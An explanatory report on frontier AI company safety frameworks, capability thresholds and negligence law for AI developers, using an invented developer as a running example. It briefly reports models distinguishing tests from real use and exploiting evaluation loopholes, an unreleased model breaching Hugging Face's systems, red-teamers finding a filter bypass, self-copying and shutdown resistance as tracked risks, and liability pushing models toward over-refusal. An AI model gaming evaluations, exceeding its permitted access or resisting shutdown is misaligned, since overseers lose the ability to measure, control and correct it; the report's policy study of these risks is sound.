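# Duty of care and safety frameworks in frontier AI development: what the commitments require and how release decisions test them

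## What a safety framework is and where the idea came from

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most powerful models for severe dangers, what protections it will add if it finds them, and when it will hold a model back. The companies that write these documents build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability of their day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or if the economic losses would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies mostly deal with everyday failures, such as wrong or offensive answers, under other policies.

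So far, companies themselves have decided much of what they must do before they train, use or release a model that could cause harm on that scale. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

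### The if-then commitment

Nearly all of these documents are based on a promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks as advance commitments to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability.

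Larkfield, an invented company, is about to release a new model. Two years ago it published a commitment that if a model can give someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology substantial help in making a known pathogen, Larkfield will not release it until safeguards keep that help from the public. Larkfield also promised to protect that model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without Larkfield's filters.

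Larkfield starts by testing a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, to learn what the model can do. It asks forty biology students to plan a laboratory procedure on a harmless stand-in organism. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. The first group gets three steps in ten right and the second group gets six. Larkfield had decided beforehand that a gap of two steps would count as a warning. Planning a procedure is very different from carrying it out, so the trial doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but Larkfield can no longer rule it out and decides to act as if it had.

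The "then" part of the commitment now applies. Larkfield trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a second program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, and pays outsiders to try to get past both. In the first week they find a phrasing that works one time in five, so Larkfield delays the launch and makes repairs. The outsiders then spend another two weeks trying and extract only fragments. An internal safety group writes up the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) and recommends release. The chief executive agrees, and Larkfield publishes its test results alongside the model. If the outsiders had kept getting through, the same commitment would have prevented the release.

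The promise depends on human judgement, even though it looks mechanical. People chose a gap of two steps as the warning sign and decided that fragments were acceptable. Larkfield could keep its commitment exactly and still have chosen badly on either point.

One reason to make the promise conditional is that it requires little agreement about the future. A person who doubts that any model will ever help with a pathogen loses nothing by signing, because they expect the condition never to be met. The other reason is that the company decides what would count as dangerous before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect. But the protections only take effect if the company detects the dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release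 and the protections would not be applied.

### The usual parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of these documents. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements.

A framework first names the risks it covers, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies differ on what else to include. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or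 impossible to remedy. It keeps a second list for dangers that do not yet meet those tests, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It deals with persuasion outside the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

Each risk usually has a capability threshold, the stated level of ability that calls for stronger protection. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Companies use evaluations to test whether a model is near a threshold. Nine companies say when or how often they will run these tests, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability when they do. That commitment matters because a test that makes too little effort to draw out a model's ability can make the model seem further from a threshold than it is.

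Safeguards are the most common element of the frameworks. All twelve companies describe measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven describe security for the model weights. Fewer say what happens when the safeguards fall short. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but the two groups differ slightly. Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), for example, set conditions only for halting deployment.

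At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All twelve frameworks have some provision for this kind of accountability and for amending the framework itself. Companies also tend to publish findings with each release, typically in a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

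METR counts whether a framework includes an element, not whether that element is binding. It counts both Meta and xAI as having capability thresholds. Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### How the idea spread

METR proposed the general idea in 2023, and OpenAI credits it in later documents as the first to do so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to try it, with a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document" on how it would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. As OpenAI pointed out in August 2026, models at the time were well short of the abilities that would pose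 such risks, and the company wanted a plan in place before those abilities arrived.

Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies. Four more companies joined later.

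The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models throughout each model's life, including before and during training and at deployment. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. This last commitment is stronger than what several companies have since put in their own frameworks, but it has a gap because each company picks its own thresholds.

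The signatories also promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had done so. They were the six companies in the table below and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories as having published nothing, including the French developer Mistral AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices.

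The companies borrowed from one another. In footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks. The documents are similar partly because of this copying, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that twelve companies independently reached the same conclusions.

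### The frameworks in force

| Company | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3 | In effect from 26 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (for legal duties) | Unnumbered | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |
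| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |

For the last four companies, the date given is the date of METR's list, not the publication date, and any of them may have issued a newer version since. These documents change quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the RSP in under three years. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that also changed the company's promise to pause. Anyone judging a past decision needs the version that was in force when the decision was made.

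On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It decided to do this because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, looked as if it might reach the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023.

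No rewritten framework had appeared by early December 2026. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, it applied the April 2025 version. OpenAI has described later changes to its practice in blog posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. To learn what OpenAI currently commits to, a reader has to combine the 2025 document with these posts, and it is not obvious which prevails where they differ.

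No Chinese company is among METR's twelve. Three that signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published no framework by December 2025. However, Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five others signed an updated text in July 2025 that also mentions misuse in "frontier fields". As Zhang and colleagues describe them, these pledges lack the if-then structure that ties a named capability to a named protection.

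The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025 as a template for other developers. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. Chinese law also requires providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mostly covers content and ordinary security, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

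### Three kinds of obligation

A safety framework is a public promise a company makes to itself. The company writes the terms, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. In October 2024, Anthropic published an unusually candid review of its first year under the RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in the new version it lengthened the interval to six months because rushed tests are worse tests. The longer interval may well be sensible, but Anthropic was judging its own lapses and changing its own deadline.

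Negligence law, by contrast, imposes a duty of care, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to harm those they foreseeably put at risk. A company can owe this duty even if it has never published a safety framework, and it cannot change the duty by revising its framework. A court applies the duty, usually after the harm has occurred, when someone who was harmed sues.

Legislators can also impose duties by statute, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to do so for frontier AI. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which turns their voluntary promises into legal duties.

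OpenAI now keeps separate documents for its own promises and its statutory duties. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, is broader in some respects. It covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a small fraction of the harm that counts as severe under the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

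One decision can engage all three kinds of obligation. Suppose Larkfield had released its model in the first week, when the outsiders were still getting through one time in five, and someone had used it to hurt people. Larkfield would have broken its own commitment, and its staff and critics could say so. The injured could sue for negligence even if Larkfield had never made the commitment. If Larkfield were a large developer in California, the state could ask whether it had followed the framework it had to publish. Real companies have begun to face questions from the state. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

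## Duty of care: what negligence law asks of an AI developer

American judges developed negligence law case by case, mostly in state courts, so its details vary by state. The person suing (the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it. They must also prove that the breach was a factual cause of their injury, that the connection was close enough to justify legal responsibility (proximate cause), and that they suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The plaintiff must show that each of these elements is more likely true than not, and the claim fails if any one is not proved.

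Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Before the release, its staff propose a $50 million safeguard that would check the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking help and monitor what they do with it. Larkfield decides against it and relies on ordinary filters, as its competitors do. A criminal gets past the filters and has the model write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm wrecks equipment at a group of hospitals, and a patient dies. A pharmacy chain that receives its prescriptions through the hospitals' computers loses two weeks' sales. The police never find the criminal, so the hospitals, the patient's family and the pharmacy chain sue Larkfield.

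### Duty

In most negligence cases, nobody disputes that the defendant owed a duty of care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that the general duty of reasonable care protects people's bodies and property and doesn't come from a contract. The hospitals can therefore sue even though they never bought anything from Larkfield.

The criminal's involvement makes the question of duty harder, because courts often hold that nobody has a duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes an exception for defendants who actively increased the danger, and the hospitals would argue that Larkfield did so by releasing the tool. But a judge can still rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases, as some courts have done for gun manufacturers, and that ruling ends the cases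 before a jury hears any evidence.

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licences. He also cites a 2008 ruling by Florida's Supreme Court that anyone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. Most customers use Larkfield's model lawfully, as they do cars, but a single misuse can hurt a great many people, as with anthrax. A ruling on Larkfield's duty of care could depend on which comparison the judge finds more natural.

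No court seems to have decided what a frontier developer owes to third parties when a criminal uses its model to harm them. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on frontier developers. The lawsuits Ramakrishnan surveys, up to mid-2026, mostly allege that chatbots harmed their own users. In the first major one, a mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling from a higher court.

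A December 2025 suit against OpenAI is closer to Larkfield's situation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. As in the hospital case, the victim wasn't the user, and another person directly caused the death. If the court rules on duty, its reasoning could be relevant to the hospital case.

### Breach and the Hand formula

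A company breaches its duty when it takes less than reasonable care. The standard is objective, so Larkfield's good intentions are not a defense. Choi writes that a court would expect a developer to know the techniques in common use, but not to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Jurors in California decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, which gives them wide discretion.

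Judges took a more exact way of thinking about the question from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a barge came loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving nobody aboard. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

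B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Few safeguards remove a risk altogether, so it is useful to compare a safeguard's cost with the expected loss it avoids. Suppose Larkfield's $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 0.5%. If the attack would do $1 billion of harm, the safeguard avoids an expected loss of 1.5% of $1 billion, or $15 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so under this test Larkfield was not negligent to leave it out. If the attack would do $10 billion of harm, the safeguard avoids an expected loss of $150 million, and Larkfield should have bought it. The expected loss avoided equals the safeguard's cost when the harm is about $3.3 billion.

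| Harm if the attack succeeds | Chance without safeguard | Chance with safeguard | Expected loss avoided | Does care require it at $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | 0.5% | $15 million | No |
| $10 billion | 2% | 0.5% | $150 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | 10% | 2.5% | $75 million | Yes |
| Nine times in ten $1 billion, otherwise $50 billion | 2% | 0.5% | $88.5 million | Yes |

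Nobody knows P or L for a new model nearly this precisely, because there is no long record of similar attacks and the model's abilities may be new. In the third row, the safeguard reduces the risk by the same proportion, but the experts start from a 10% chance instead of 2%, and the answer changes. Two honest witnesses could easily differ by that much.

The last row is the hardest case for a developer. The most likely harm is still $1 billion, so a company that plans for that case would reject the safeguard. But a one-in-ten chance that a successful attack does $50 billion of harm raises the average harm to $5.9 billion, and most of the expected loss comes from an outcome that probably won't happen. Whether Larkfield was careless depends mainly on how much weight a court gives that outcome.

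The burden is also uncertain, because it includes losses to other people. Identity checks would deter some security researchers who would have used the model to find and fix flaws. If their lost work is worth $120 million, the burden rises to $170 million, and the safeguard fails the cost-benefit test even when the attack would do $10 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan considers courts' ability to weigh benefits to outsiders a major advantage of negligence law. It also gives developers a flexible defence, because those benefits are as hard to measure as the risks.

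Few juries will do this calculation. AI Frontiers describes the same factors in words (foreseeable risk, gravity of harm and burden of safeguards) and warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways. Much of the evidence would come from Larkfield itself, including its test results, its published framework and the staff memo proposing the safeguard.

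### When a whole industry takes too little care

Larkfield would reply that its competitors used the same filters. Hand addressed that argument in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Other vessels had heard storm warnings by radio, but these tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply them. Hand still held the owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

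If every laboratory pays outsiders to attack its filters for one week before releasing its model, a jury could still find that a week was too short, and no laboratory could use the others' practice as an excuse. But when a company falls short of an industry standard, courts generally treat that as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. So when one laboratory adopts a better safeguard and others follow, the holdouts become easier to sue. Similarly, breaking a safety statute can by itself prove a breach, while obeying it helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

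Winning such a case could be hard. The plaintiffs need an expert who can tell a jury that the usual practice was too weak, and Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier companies run many of the leading independent testing groups. Some may still own shares in those companies, and their groups depend on the companies for access to models. If all the companies share a weak practice, few people will have seen a stronger one in use.

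The law is more lenient with some professions. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by following an established custom among doctors, even a minority one, because medicine has competing schools of thought. Choi suggests that this "customary care" standard arguably suits AI better, since methods change quickly and experts disagree about what is reasonable. He argues that it would still exclude obviously unacceptable practices and would require experts to testify in court about the custom. But there are thousands of doctors and only a few frontier developers, which already copy from one another's frameworks. If custom set the standard, those few companies would come close to writing their own law, which is what Hand refused to let the tug owners do.

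### Cause

The hospitals have to show that the attack would not have happened without Larkfield's carelessness. Showing that the criminal used Larkfield's model isn't enough, because he might have got past the identity checks with a stolen passport or used a competitor's model instead. On the original figures, the safeguard would have stopped three attacks in four, so it would more likely than not have stopped this one.

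But a court can find that a developer should have used a safeguard and still be unable to conclude that its absence caused a particular attack. Suppose the safeguard would have cut the chance of an attack only from 2% to 1.2%. With $10 billion at stake, it would have reduced expected losses by $80 million and passed Hand's test, so omitting it was negligent. But it would have prevented only two in five attacks, so the hospitals could not show that it would probably have prevented theirs. Under the ordinary rule of proof they would lose, as would every later victim in the same position.

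Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, has argued that this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers, because models are so opaque that nobody can trace an injury to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the requirement before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. A federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That rule would help the hospitals, but each court would decide whether to apply it to AI.

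The method of release also affects whether a plaintiff can prove causation. If customers reach the model through Larkfield's servers, the company's logs may show what the criminal asked for. If Larkfield had published the weights, the criminal could have run the model on his own machine and left no such record. The need to prove causation therefore favors developers who choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, because a jury may count the decision to publish the weights against the company.

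Proximate cause concerns whether the link between the carelessness and the injury is too remote. Under the modern approach, a crime by someone else breaks that link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Larkfield would have trouble arguing that a cyberattack was unforeseeable, because AI companies, probably including Larkfield, publicly warn of such attacks. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

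Developers have a better argument against liability when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently than when they blame the model's own unpredictability. Choi thinks a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible for what the system does, and California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

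### Damage

Negligence law was made for injuries like the ruined equipment and the patient's death. The pharmacies have a weaker claim because they lost money but suffered no property damage. Courts often reject claims for purely economic loss because a single accident can spread such losses almost without limit. Some states allow exceptions, and courts have been more willing to allow such claims after data breaches. Even so, much of the harm from a cyberattack can be purely economic. The L in Hand's formula may therefore include billions of dollars that nobody can sue for, and a company that considers only its own legal exposure will spend too little on safeguards.

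Ramakrishnan describes a case in which the victim might recover nothing. A model repeatedly breaks into a company's database and destroys no data, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and defend itself. A person who did this might have committed a crime, yet under current law the developer has no duty of care to prevent this kind of loss. He suggests that courts create one by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them.

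A negligence claim requires that someone was injured. If Larkfield skips the safeguard and the 2% risk never results in injury, it owes nothing, however reckless the decision was.

### Negligence or strict liability

Most legal scholars who write about AI have favored liability rules other than negligence. One alternative is products liability, the law of defective products, which a court might apply if it decides a model is a product. Another is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

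Ramakrishnan defends negligence law mainly because it covers so much. Products liability applies only when a company sells or distributes something. If an insider steals Larkfield's weights before release, or a spy intercepts them on their way to a government laboratory for testing, Larkfield has distributed nothing. The same is true when a model does harm while only the company's own staff are using it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. Products liability also may not cover weights that a company gives away without a commercial motive. Negligence law can apply in all these cases because it concerns how the company behaved, whether or not it sold anything.

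Weil, by contrast, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law requires too little. A driver who hits someone can be held liable for speeding or texting, but courts don't ask whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil similarly expects courts to ask whether a developer did the usual testing and training, but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that the courts found had done so would probably escape liability if someone tricked its model into running a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the protections were unlikely to hold.

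*The T.J. Hooper* is only a partial answer to Weil. It allows a court to demand more than the industry provides, but the owner in that case could have bought a radio. There may not yet be an equivalent precaution for some of the dangers of frontier AI. Weil argues that the best practices known may not be good enough, and that the responsible course may then be to wait.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges don't second-guess ordinary car journeys because society accepts the risks of driving, but he sees no comparable acceptance of releasing an AI system that might do serious and unpredictable harm. He also says he found no case in which a developer argued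 that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. When sued over a teenager's suicide, for example, OpenAI instead claimed that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

Ramakrishnan seems right that courts can rule this way, but it is less clear that they often will. The Pennsylvania court was considering a drug too harmful for any patient, while Larkfield's model is useful to nearly everyone who pays for it. Ramakrishnan says judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful abilities off the market. The hospitals' claim could be among those dismissed. And Weil expects the defence "we tested it thoroughly and took reasonable steps" to succeed.

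Under strict liability, the hospitals would not have to prove that Larkfield was careless. Weil argues that developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and that they should have to pay for the harm so that they use this knowledge. He thinks this would slow AI only where the expected harm begins to approach the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow. Choi cautions that if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability won't draw out any useful knowledge and will only penalise them for releasing the model. Someone who thinks AI is not ready for the public may want that penalty.

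Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would pay for all of the harm from its model but collect only part of the benefit. The model would too often refuse to write code that is probably for honest use but could help an attacker, because the developer would pay for the rare attack and gain little from the many honest uses. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse, and a subsidy aimed at particular abilities would be very hard to design.

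Existing case law also weighs against Weil's argument. Courts have generally imposed this kind of strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them, and here the user is the criminal, not the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. An influential restatement of the law excludes activities in common use, so the argument would weaken as more companies build powerful models. Legislators could ignore these precedents, but they would have to specify which abilities trigger strict liability. That seems easy for a model that can attack a power grid on its own, but harder for one that finds flaws in complicated code.

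Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that would give some victims part of what strict liability offers. It would let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless when a model plainly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself. This seems likely to help the families in the chatbot suits more than the hospitals, since a determined criminal got Larkfield's model to do what it did.

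### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay out more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one costs it nothing extra. Insurance may not cover the rest. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, for which the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works especially badly here. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three levels of safety spending for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

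| Safety spending | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected payout if always liable | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic level is cheapest for the company, at $60 million including its expected payout, compared with $75 million for the advanced level. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced level as reasonable, the company can spend $50 million on it and avoid liability, so it has a reason to choose it over the basic level.

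However, negligence loses its advantage at the comprehensive level. Hand's formula requires that level of care, since the extra $150 million avoids $800 million of expected harm. But if a court insisted on it, the company could either spend $200 million to be safe from liability or stay at the basic level for a total of $60 million. On money alone, it would choose to be negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive level too, but on these numbers the incentive isn't enough. The table leaves out that executives also care about their reputations and about not destroying their own company.

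Weil would deal with such harms through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it created as well as for the injury. He concedes that this works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a court could collect at most $5 billion per near miss and there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, payments would total $50 billion, well short of the $200 billion harm. With a thousand near misses, the payments would more than cover it. A near miss would also have to injure someone in a way the law compensates, and a break-in that destroys nothing might not qualify.

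Any form of liability also gives companies a reason not to look for danger. A developer that tests its model and records the results may create evidence that it knew of a risk. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI, where society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Larkfield's staff proposed their safeguard in a memo that may be the hospitals' best evidence, and a more cynical company would have discouraged them from writing it. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. Weil puts more trust in liability, but he would consider requiring official approval, as for new drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

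## Capability thresholds: what triggers a commitment

A safety framework can require a company to act before anyone is hurt, once the company decides that a model has reached a capability threshold. The threshold is an ability that would make severe harm more likely without added protection. A test score is only evidence that a model has that ability. Larkfield's trial with forty students, for instance, was one way to find out whether its model had reached the threshold.

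### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. The High threshold covers abilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold covers abilities that could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the table, CB stands for chemical and biological weapons, CBRN adds radiological and nuclear weapons, and a zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

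| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
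| Biology, higher level | CB-2: replaces the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | None |
| Cyberattack, lower level | None in the RSP | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Cyber uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
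| Cyberattack, higher level | None in the RSP | Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | None |
| AI research, lower level | None | High: is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Acceleration level 1: has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
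| AI research, higher level | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Automation level 1: could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

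The companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When the baseline is fixed in the past, small increases add up. If Larkfield compared each model only with the one before it, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any of them reaching the threshold. But an old baseline is hard to test against. A control group that searches today's internet will find AI-written pages, so a trial will tend to understate how much more help people get now than they did in 2021.

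Most of the thresholds also depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" that the company must interpret. In April, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the new tier but points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the company doesn't explain the difference.

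OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more concrete, since a tester can at least try to count working exploits. Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold. The company does test for dangerous cyber abilities, and in June 2026 it restricted the cyber abilities of its new model's public version, but the RSP doesn't specify how capable a model must be before Anthropic has to restrict it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's numerical thresholds for AI research are far apart. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress and kept it there, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition. The model responsible could still meet OpenAI's definition if the company judged it to be a superhuman researcher.

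### From a scenario to a duty

A company starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who might do harm, how, and what currently stops them. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asks how much more harm a particular kind of attacker could do in a given scenario with a model's help. For cyberattacks, it considers how much the model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack. If a company leaves out a scenario, it will probably have no test for it.

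The company then builds tests around the scenario. OpenAI tests biological knowledge across five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the weapon's release, using a version of the model that almost never refuses. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after they are released.

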